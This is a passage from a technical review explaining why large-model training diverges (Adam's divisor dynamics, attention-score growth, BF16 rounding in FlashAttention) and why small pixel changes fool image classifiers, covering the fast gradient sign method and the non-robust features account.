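At the usual setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the limit is $38/\eta$, nineteen times higher than without momentum. Bai and colleagues tested this on a quadratic loss with curvature 1. At every learning rate they tried, the loss jumped when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reached about 38.

### Early layers with vanishing gradients

Molybog and colleagues at Meta tried to reproduce PaLM's loss spikes with different hardware, code and data. They trained models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The loss spiked often in the largest model, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the two smallest had no spikes.

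Their explanation is that once the early layers have learned useful features, the gradients there can shrink below $\epsilon$, as happened in four layers of the largest model. This constant then dominates Adam's divisor, so the layer's weights barely change. Because of this, and because very large batches average out most of the noise, the layer gets nearly the same tiny gradient at every step. For each weight, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ settles near plus or minus one, but $\epsilon$ keeps the actual updates near zero.

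Meanwhile the later layers keep learning. Eventually a batch arrives for which the early features are wrong, and the early layers' gradients jump above $\epsilon$. If a weight's gradient has long been $10^{-10}$ and jumps to $10^{-7}$, its update grows from 0.01 to 0.31 times the learning rate in one step, given the team's settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. When this happens across a whole layer, the model changes enough to make the next gradients larger still. Molybog and colleagues compare the result to a chain reaction. It ends when the gradients no longer agree from one step to the next. Most spikes in the largest model ended within about a dozen steps.

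The account fits PaLM's check well. Skipping a batch removes the trigger, and the same batch does not cause a jump when the early layers' updates are in their normal state. The relevant correlation is between successive steps within a layer, not between layers.

The evidence is mostly observational. In the 546-billion-parameter model, gradients in the early layers rose one step before the loss did. Molybog and colleagues found layers whose updates had split into two groups, one positive and one negative, in the models that spiked but not in the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models. However, their argument that such updates make training diverge treats the network's curvature as that of a random matrix. The theory also doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down. The closest they came to an intervention was in initial experiments, where they monitored the distribution of the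 updates and lowered $\epsilon$ or reset Adam's averages when it changed, which kept the two groups from forming.

### A divisor that lags behind

Bai and colleagues also start with shrinking gradients, but in their account the trouble is the delay in $v_t$, and no unusual batch is needed. If the gradients become negligible, $v_t$ shrinks by a factor of $\beta_2$ per step. At the default $\beta_2 = 0.999$, its square root halves in

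$$\frac{2 \ln 2}{-\ln 0.999} \approx 1{,}386 \text{ steps}$$

so the effective step size doubles about every 1,400 steps while the learning rate stays the same.

They divide a spike into five stages. In the first, the loss falls steadily. In the second, gradients shrink in some layers, and $v_t$ shrinks with them, which raises the preconditioned sharpness. In the third, the preconditioned sharpness crosses the stability limit and the gradients start to grow, but $v_t$ still reflects past gradients and may keep shrinking. The fourth stage begins once the gradients are large enough to make $v_t$ grow, which shortens the steps. In the fifth, the preconditioned sharpness drops below the limit and the loss falls again.

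On the one-weight bowl, with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, Adam crossed the limit at step 782, but $v_t$ didn't start rising until step 845. At the measured rate of decay, the preconditioned sharpness would have risen to about 37 percent above the limit by then. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v_t$ followed the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated. Lowering $\beta_2$ helps because $v_t$ stays close to the current squared gradient and starts to rise soon after the gradient does. It doesn't keep the divisor large, since $v_t$ then decays even faster when gradients vanish.

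Crossing the limit doesn't raise the loss at once, because the weights may hardly be moving in the unstable direction. Bai and colleagues therefore measure curvature along the gradient. For plain gradient descent, a step changes the loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,|g|^2 + \tfrac12 \eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. This is positive when

$$\frac{g^\top H g}{|g|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

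For Adam, the analysis uses the preconditioned Hessian and includes the effect of momentum. In a small network trained with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the stability limit at step 179, but the loss did not spike until step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed the limit.

Noise from random batches makes this measure less reliable in language models. For a transformer with 10 million parameters, Bai and colleagues took the lowest value over three consecutive steps, and this minimum exceeded the limit at all seven spikes and nowhere else. One of the three steps comes after the step being tested, so this version can identify a spike but gives less warning of it.

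The strongest evidence comes from changing $\beta_2$. Lowering it made spikes rarer in the 10-million-parameter model and in a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 just as a spike began in a small network also prevented the spike, but this test is much cruder. It at least halves the step of every weight whose $\sqrt{v_t}$ is below 0.1, so it resembles lowering the learning rate.

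### Sharper ground or a smaller divisor

Bai and colleagues report that Adam produces loss spikes even on a quadratic loss, where the curvature never changes. They raise this as an objection to other researchers' explanation that regions of lower loss are also sharper, so a successful run eventually reaches a region too sharp for its learning rate. In one of Bai and colleagues' small networks, the ordinary sharpness levelled off early while the preconditioned sharpness kept rising until the loss jumped.

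This shows that the loss can spike without the loss landscape becoming sharper, though sharpening may still contribute to some spikes. Bai and colleagues expect the two causes to act together in large models and say that separating them remains an open problem. The paper's lay summary nevertheless extends the finding from these much smaller models to the massive networks behind today's language models.

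In the Meta runs, Molybog and colleagues trained all four models with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which is already in the range that Bai and colleagues recommend as a remedy, but the two largest were still unstable. Perhaps the optimizer still adapts too slowly with this setting at that scale, or perhaps those spikes had another cause, such as growing attention scores or rounding errors.

The accounts also disagree about $\epsilon$. Molybog and colleagues argue that it hides the agreement between gradients until the gradients suddenly exceed it, so they suggest lowering it or setting it to zero. Bai and colleagues' account implies that a larger $\epsilon$ should prevent spikes by keeping the divisor from getting too small. Training copies of one large model that differ only in $\epsilon$ could test this disagreement. The two papers studied models of very different sizes, and both mechanisms may be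 real.

### Does pretraining run at the edge?

If language models normally train at the edge of stability, being close to the limit can't by itself explain a rare spike. Whether they do was hard to check, because computing the Hessian of a large model is so expensive. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. (An earlier workshop version reported models of up to 1.7 billion.)

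At each checkpoint they replaced the real loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at various learning rates. In directions where the loss curves downward, $\lambda$ is negative and $1 - \eta\lambda$ exceeds 1 at any learning rate, so the approximation always diverges, although the real training doesn't. They first added just enough upward curvature to cancel this. In one example, the simulation then stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

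Many checkpoints were this close to the limit. Training left the edge once the learning rate was small enough, and it stayed away from the edge when batches were small. In one set of runs, models with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences spent much of training at the edge, while those with batches of 256 were stable after the early phase at every learning rate tested. When the peak learning rate was far too high, the actual rate averaged about ten times the estimated limit. Training can therefore continue well beyond the point where the bowl model predicts an explosion, although these runs ended with a higher loss.

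Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, dispute the finding about small batches. The simulations in the workshop version lasted at most 50 steps, so those with small batches covered very little text. Meterez and colleagues ran theirs for a fixed amount of text, varying both learning rate and batch size. Their 150-million-parameter model was usually within a factor of two of instability, even with one sequence per batch. With small batches, the instability came from random differences between batches, which can make the weights' average squared distance grow even when their average position is stable.

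They also measured how long the quadratic approximation stays accurate. It predicted the fall in the loss to within 10 percent for less than 2 percent of the run when started from checkpoints in the first half of training. When started from the 80 percent mark or later, it stayed that accurate for at least 5 percent of the run. The approximation is therefore a better guide to late spikes than to early ones.

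Neither study settles the dispute over Adam, because both froze its divisor during the simulations, and Bai and colleagues blame the way the divisor changes. Freezing it exposed another problem. If a token is absent from the data for long enough, $v_t$ for its embedding shrinks almost to zero, and when the token returns, dividing by that old value produces an enormous step. Meterez and colleagues had to remove the 1 percent of sequences with the most extreme effects because almost every simulation would otherwise have diverged.

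In ordinary training, Adam's divisor includes the returning gradient immediately, which limits the size of the update. If the running averages of the gradient and its square have both faded to zero and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the first step is $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this factor is 3.2 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ but only 0.45 for $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which may be another reason why a lower $\beta_2$ makes spikes rarer.

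### An optimizer that resets its averages

In 2025, Tianjin Huang and colleagues designed an optimizer based on a different diagnosis. They found that individual gradients in language-model training can be up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and argued that the harm persists because Adam's running averages retain them. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, one such gradient makes a weight's $v_t$ about 1,000 times larger and the divisor, its square root, about 32 times larger. The divisor then takes about 1,400 steps to halve, so the weight learns very slowly for thousands of steps.

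Their optimizer, SPAM (Spike-Aware Adam with Momentum Reset), clips gradients that are far larger than their recent average and periodically resets Adam's averages. It did better than Adam in pretraining models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence that the remedy works than that the diagnosis is correct, because the clipping would also limit the growing gradients in the third stage of Bai and colleagues' account, where the divisor is too small instead of too large.

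## How do attention scores and rounding errors make training diverge?

Adam's running averages can make the loss jump in almost any network. Transformers have a further weak point in the scores that decide which tokens an attention head copies from. The score between a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the queries and keys both grow to 3.2 times their length, the scores become about 20, 10 and 0, and the first token gets 99.995 percent of the weight. Researchers call such weights nearly one-hot.

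A head in this state learns erratically. The derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which falls from 0.22 to 0.00005 in the example, so most positions send back almost no gradient. But when two large scores are nearly tied, the head is very sensitive to small relative changes in them. Scores of 100 and 99 give the first token 73 percent of the weight, and raising the second score by 2 percent cuts that to 27 percent. The same relative change to scores of 1 and 0.99 leaves both weights close to one half. The gradient for a query is also proportional to the keys, so large keys increase it further.

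*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues at Google, 2023) reports that models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand steps, with extremely large attention scores and almost one-hot attention weights. Following unpublished work by Justin Gilmer and others, the team applied layer normalization to the queries and keys before multiplying them, and the 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged. This query-key normalization gives each vector a length of about $\sqrt d$, so apart from any learned rescaling no score can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is about 11 for the 128-entry heads of the 22-billion-parameter model.

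### Entropy collapse

At Apple, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, measured how concentrated attention is by its entropy, $-\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$. The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, and the nearly one-hot ones have about 0.0005. In image, speech and translation models, the entropy dropped to near zero at about the same time as training became unstable. (Rank collapse makes the gradients for queries and keys vanish, but entropy collapse tends to come with large gradients.)

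One experiment tested whether low entropy causes instability by multiplying all the attention scores in a vision transformer by ten partway through training. When this was done at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy fell to near zero, sharpness crossed the stability limit and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less, sharpness stayed below the limit and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy.

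They also proved that the lowest possible entropy falls exponentially as the combined query and key weights grow. Their remedy, σReparam, therefore controls the size of each weight matrix:

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\, W$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector, and $\gamma$ is a single learned number. In translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, a design called DeepNorm diverged in two of three runs without σReparam and in none with it. But with the original transformer's normalization, all three runs at that depth failed even with σReparam.

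Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes the instability. Their temperature experiment is a crude intervention because suddenly multiplying every score by ten disrupts whatever the network has learned.

### Small models at high learning rates

Repeatedly making an 8-billion-parameter model diverge is expensive, but Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that much smaller models fail in the same way if the learning rate is high enough. They trained language models of many sizes at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each size, they averaged the gap between each run's final loss and the best final loss, using the starting loss for runs that diverged. This average is high for a model that trains well only in a narrow range of learning rates.

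Without query-key normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Adding it allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to train at a learning rate as high as 0.3. The maximal update parametrization kept the best learning rate steady across model sizes, but models still needed query-key normalization at high learning rates.

The scores grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because the angle between them shrank. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that attention fails first because its scores depend on two sets of weights multiplied together. If all the weights double, an ordinary layer's output doubles, but the scores quadruple. Replacing the softmax with another function didn't stop the growth, so one-hot attention weights can't be what starts it. *QUEST* (2026) describes a feedback loop that could start it. If attending to a token lowers the loss, training lengthens that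 token's key and the queries that attend to it, and longer keys in turn make the queries grow.

The second instability they reproduced affects the logits for the next token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop them all from drifting together. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, they became very negative late in training and the loss diverged. PaLM's developers had already used a remedy called z-loss, which adds a small penalty to the loss:

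$$10^{-4} \, (\ln Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

where $y_j$ is the logit for token $j$. It worked in the small models too, and so did weight decay (shrinking all the weights slightly at each step) in the larger ones.

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict a failure. They recorded the largest attention score in the first layer 2,000 steps into each run and, for each learning rate, fitted a quadratic curve relating that score to model size. Every run in which the score exceeded 10,000 diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, no model's score had yet exceeded 10,000, but the curve predicted that the next size, 4.8 billion parameters, would exceed it. They trained that model without normalization, and it diverged. Its largest score was also close to the predicted value.

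This was one of the few predictions in the field made before the training run, and it gave a number as well as an outcome. However, it was tested only once, and the threshold of 10,000 came from observation. A separate experiment checked the threshold by forcing attention scores of a chosen size on a model with 10 million parameters. The model's loss got worse at scores of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The method applies to slow divergence but not to sudden spikes like those in PaLM's training.

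Another problem found with the same approach was that gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, until they were about as small as Adam's constant $\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, and raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the model diverge. These results support Molybog and colleagues' advice to lower $\epsilon$, at least at that size and learning rate.

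### Normalizing or clipping

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes query-key normalization as widely adopted but argues that it discards the information in query and key lengths. A query's length sets how selective a head is at that position, and a key's length sets how strongly a token attracts attention. Its proposed alternative, which encodes lengths as bounded wave patterns, reached a lower loss in models from 190 million to 7 billion parameters.

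Normalization can also fail to limit the scores. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose scores kept growing even though it normalized its queries and keys. The model was trained with Muon, an optimizer that reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally large in every direction. The model normalized all the heads in a layer together, so individual heads could still grow. With 32 heads, one head could account for the full length of both the query and key vectors, and its scores could reach 32 times the limit that applies when each head is normalized separately. Switching to separate normalization, with all other settings the same, stopped the growth. Learned rescaling after normalization can also let scores exceed the limit, and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model for tables of data whose released version omits this rescaling.

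*Kimi K2* (2025) reports a different solution, called QK-clip, for a language model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token. According to Kimi's own post about the model, the optimizer finds the largest score $s$ after every step and compares it with a threshold $t$. It then multiplies the query weights by $\eta^{\alpha}$ and the key weights by $\eta^{1-\alpha}$, where

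$$\eta = \min\!\left(\frac{t}{s},\, 1\right)$$

and $\alpha$ divides the correction between them. If the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400, $\eta$ is 0.25. With $\alpha = 1/2$, both sets of weights are halved and the score drops to 100. Below the threshold nothing changes, so queries and keys keep their different lengths.

The team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, an impressive improvement on PaLM's record, but one smooth run doesn't show how many spikes clipping prevented. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compared clipping with normalization in models with 400 million parameters. The largest score in the clipped model hovered around the threshold, while the largest score in the normalized model stayed lower and had fewer large spikes.

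High attention scores aren't always a fault. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a clipping threshold of 100 would have shrunk about 27 heads in an already trained model. These heads had large scores by design because they were attention sinks, which concentrate their attention on a token that matters little. Their scores hardly grew during fine-tuning, so clipping was unnecessary.

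### A rounding error that adds up

Training can also diverge because of how the computer stores numbers. Much of the arithmetic in large models uses BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. FlashAttention, a popular method that computes attention in blocks to save memory, often runs in this format. For over two years, users reported that GPT-2 models trained this way suddenly diverged after several thousand steps, but nobody knew why. Switching to ordinary attention or 32-bit arithmetic avoided the failure but was less efficient.

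Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model and saved the order of the batches so that every later run used the same data. They then changed one thing at a time. Turning off the division into blocks made no difference. Training still failed when only the second layer used FlashAttention, and removing FlashAttention from that layer alone prevented the failure. Computing the output of six of the layer's twelve heads in 32-bit precision also prevented it. They traced the failure to one operation, the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors.

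The problem starts in the softmax. To avoid huge numbers, the code subtracts the largest score in each row from every score in that row before taking exponentials, then divides the exponentials by their sum. Before the division, the largest score therefore has a weight of $e^0 = 1$, and if two scores tie for the largest, both have a weight of exactly 1.

A weight of 1 leaves a value unchanged, so the code adds two BF16 numbers directly. Some entries of the value vectors were negative for nearly all tokens. The sum of two such numbers often needs one more binary digit than BF16 can hold. If the extra digit is 0, dropping it causes almost no error. If it is 1, the exact sum lies about halfway between two BF16 numbers, and small negative terms from other tokens make it round to the more negative one, so the large errors all have the same sign. In Qiu and Yao's example, a sum of −4.70399 becomes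 −4.71875. Weights below 1 usually give products with a more varied mix of digits, so their rounding errors tend to cancel.

These errors then enter the gradient. For each token position, the backward pass needs

$$\delta = \sum_i g_i \, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is an entry of the head's output and $g_i$ is the loss's gradient with respect to it. In the affected entries $g_i$ was usually negative too, and a negative error times a negative gradient makes $\delta$ too large.

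If $e_T$ is the error in $\delta$ at position $T$, the gradient for the query weights is wrong by

$$\alpha \sum_T e_T \, c_T^\top x_T$$

Here $\alpha$ is now the constant that scales the scores, $x_T$ is the layer's input, and $c_T$ is the average of the keys weighted by attention. Each product $c_T^\top x_T$ is a matrix of rank 1, so it changes the weights along a single direction. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were similar across tokens and training steps. The errors $e_T$ also added up to a positive number over the hundred steps before the failure. A thousand errors of size 1 typically add up to about 32 if their signs are random, but to 1,000 if their signs are the same. The errors therefore kept changing the query weights in the same direction until the weights and activations grew abnormally large and the loss exploded.

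The fix prevents the first step of this failure. When a row has tied largest scores, the modified code subtracts a different number so that no temporary weight equals 1. If the tied scores are 3, for instance, it can subtract 6, which gives them weights of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. The final division cancels the change, so the output is the same in exact arithmetic. With this fix, training did not diverge in 600,000 steps for the small model, under either Adam with weight decay or Muon, or in 100,000 steps for a larger GPT-2 model.

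This is unusually good evidence for a local mechanism, because the fix changes the rounding without changing the mathematical function. But Qiu and Yao studied only this failure in GPT-2 models and had not yet tested 8-bit formats. They also suggest that query-key normalization works by making the error directions less similar, but this is still a guess.

### Telling the causes apart

Reports from 2026 trace similar spikes to different causes. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), two early spikes came from pieces of data with very little variety, such as a single repeated token. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) attributes some of its spikes to Muon, which is sensitive to rounding when it calculates each update. It also describes activations that grew extremely large in only a few of the model's experts, the subnetworks that each process some of the tokens.

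An engineer can separate these causes by restarting the run several times from the same checkpoint, with the same batches, and changing one thing each time.

| Suspected cause | What to look for | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | The largest scores in a few heads climb before the loss does | Rescale the query and key weights in those heads |
| Rounding | Some weights drift steadily in one direction | Run one operation at a time in 32-bit precision |
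| Unusual data | The batch contains repeated or duplicated text | Train on that batch from another checkpoint |
| Adam's slow divisor | Preconditioned sharpness crosses its limit | Lower $\beta_2$ |

Nvidia trained the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) mostly with 4-bit numbers. The model diverged, and a copy that had switched entirely to BF16 diverged in a similar way, so the failure didn't require staying in 4-bit arithmetic. But this doesn't rule out rounding errors as the cause, because the copy started from weights that 4-bit training had produced, and Qiu and Yao's failure happened in BF16.

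Large attention scores can also have more than one cause. In Qiu and Yao's runs, rounding errors made the query weights grow, which can raise the scores, so an engineer who normalized the queries and keys might stop the failure but misidentify its cause. Wortsman and colleagues also trained in BF16, so their runs alone can't rule out a contribution from rounding. Repeating one of those runs with attention in 32-bit precision would show whether the scores still grow.

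## Why can an imperceptible change to an image fool a classifier?

An image classifier can finish training without trouble, label new photographs correctly, and still mislabel copies of those photographs that look unchanged to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these altered copies adversarial examples. To make one, they held the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of an image $x$. They searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network give a wrong label $l$ by minimizing

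$$c\,|r| + L(x + r,\, l)$$

where $L$ is the loss for the wrong label and $c$ sets how much the size of the change counts.

The search succeeded on every image tested, in every network. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled a set of altered photographs as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in a digital image. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.06 cut one network's accuracy to zero, while noise with a typical size of 1 left about half the answers correct, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

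Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that images made to fool one network often fool others. Szegedy and colleagues trained separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training digits. Images altered to fool one network caused 26 percent errors in a network of a different size trained on the same half, and 6 percent in a network trained on the other half. Noise of about the same size caused 2 to 3 percent errors. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98 and 43 percent, while noise of that size still caused less than 3 percent.

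An early guess was that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the space of possible images. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains an image from one, yet so numerous that one lies near almost every image. This explains how a network can do well on ordinary tests and still be easy to fool, but not why two networks trained on different sets of digit images should have pockets in the same places.

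### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that nothing so exotic is needed. Consider a linear classifier, which computes its score as $w \cdot x$. Suppose an attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice is to move every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size $m$, the score then changes by

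$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If each weight has size 0.05 and each input changes by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 4.8. In a classifier with two classes, that turns a 95 percent probability into about 13 percent. If the signs of the changes are random, the total grows only as $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and the score typically moves by 0.09.

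Deep networks aren't linear, but ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, and designers favour nearly linear behaviour because it makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear near each image and changed the pixels by

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the earlier search took many steps. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, it raised a deep network's error rate to 89.4 percent. As an image was moved further in the same direction, the logits changed almost linearly. The wrong label also persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

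The linear account also offers a reason for transfer. Networks trained on the same task should learn roughly the same weights, so a direction that fools one should fool another. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an image, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. A network whose units respond only near particular inputs agreed with the deep network 54.3 percent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain all the errors that networks share.

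Later measurements weakened the account further. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output passes through more linear pieces along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict version of the account more clearly than the loose one, because the output can still rise fairly steadily across many pieces. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found adversarial examples whose changes pointed partly against the gradient, which a linear approximation can't predict.

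The account also doesn't explain why training produces weights that align with patterns people can't see. If those patterns were useless for telling a cat from a truck, it would be strange for separate networks to keep learning them.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

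$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \, f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \, f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and a permitted change can move the feature by 0.5 in either direction. In the worst case the correlation becomes −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 that the attacker can move by only 0.1 still has a correlation of 0.7 in the worst case.

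Standard training rewards features only for their correlation with the label on ordinary images, so it does not favor features that stay predictive when an image is slightly changed. This account treats the vulnerability as a property of the data as well as the network, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it by changing only the data.

They first built a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set. They started with a network that had already learned to resist attacks and took $g(x)$, the activations in its second-to-last layer, as the list of features it used. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels to minimize

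$$\| g(x_r) - g(x) \|$$

They gave the result, $x_r$, the label of $x$. It matched $x$ in the features that the resistant network used, while its other features came mostly from a random image and so gave little information about the label. As a control, they repeated the process using an ordinary network's features. They then trained new networks in the standard way on each dataset. The table gives percent accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The limits of 0.25 and 0.5 apply to the Euclidean length of the whole change. If spread evenly, a change of length 0.5 shifts each input by about 2 of its 255 steps.

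| Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained to resist attacks, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Standard training doesn't normally make networks resistant to attack, but it did when features were removed from the data. The control shows that the editing process alone doesn't produce this resistance. Networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the dataset was not just a coded copy of the first network's weights. But much of the original network's resistance was lost. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and tested the networks against larger changes, up to 8/255 per input. Under attack, a network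 trained on the robust dataset had an accuracy of 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly to resist attacks.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In a second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a new class, and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class. A person looking at this training set sees dogs labelled as frogs and horses as ships, for no visible reason.

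They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set, which had unaltered images and correct labels. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, it classified 87.9 percent correctly.

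In a harder version, every class got the label of the next class in the list, so all dog images were labeled as frogs. The visible content of an image then also predicted its training label, so a network that learned only from what people see would label an ordinary test photograph of a dog as a frog. Instead, the network gave test photographs the correct label 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted label 16.2 percent of the time. On the nine-class ImageNet task, accuracy was 64.4 percent.

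The test images contained no adversarial changes, so the second network must have learned patterns that occur naturally in photographs of dogs and that the small changes had added to other images. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing from them about real dogs. On a second test set, which other researchers had collected to check CIFAR-10 results, accuracy was 55 percent with the random labels and 44 percent with the shifted ones.

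The small changes may also have added faint traces of visible features, which could have helped the network trained on random labels. That explains the shifted-label result poorly, because the strong visible features in those images would have taught the network the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the shifted-label experiment with changes computed against an attack-resistant network, which small changes rarely fool. The new network gave the correct label only 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted one 65.5 percent, so it had learned the visible content.

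These results establish that networks learn useful non-robust features, even when visible features compete with them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean every adversarial example exploits such features. Crawford and colleagues and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) dispute how widely the account applies.

The non-robust features explanation accounts for transfer better than earlier explanations do. Separate samples of photographs contain the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of these features affects networks trained on either sample. Ilyas and colleagues made the images with shifted labels by attacking a 50-layer residual network, then trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the residual network's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures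 are a small sample, but the pocket guess gives no reason to expect this pattern.

### Two ways to measure a small change

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case in which they could calculate the vulnerability exactly. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The two clouds are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of

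$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$$

so it divides each input's mean by its variance to get the weight.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, the first with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are then 1 and 40, because the second input, though small, is consistent. This classifier is right 98.7 percent of the time. An attacker who can move a point by a distance of 0.2 will change mostly the second input, shifting the score by 8 when its average is 5. Accuracy falls to 9 percent. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 84 percent of the time, and 79 percent under the same attack.

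The data and the attacker measure distance differently. Relative to the data's spread, moving the second input by 0.2 is an enormous change of four standard deviations. By ordinary Euclidean distance, which stands in for human judgement of how much an image has changed, it is as small as moving the first input by 0.2. Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability comes from this mismatch. If the attacker pays a price $C$ for the size of a change, the attack raises the classifier's loss by an amount proportional to

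$$\sum_i \left[\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2 - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance in direction $i$. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction. With $C = 1$ and two variances of 2, the sum is 6. With variances of 1.1 and 2.9, it is about 121.

They also showed what training against attacks does in this model. The classifier learns the same means but behaves as if the variances were larger, and the smallest variances grow most in proportion:

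$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12 \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac14 \Sigma^2}$$

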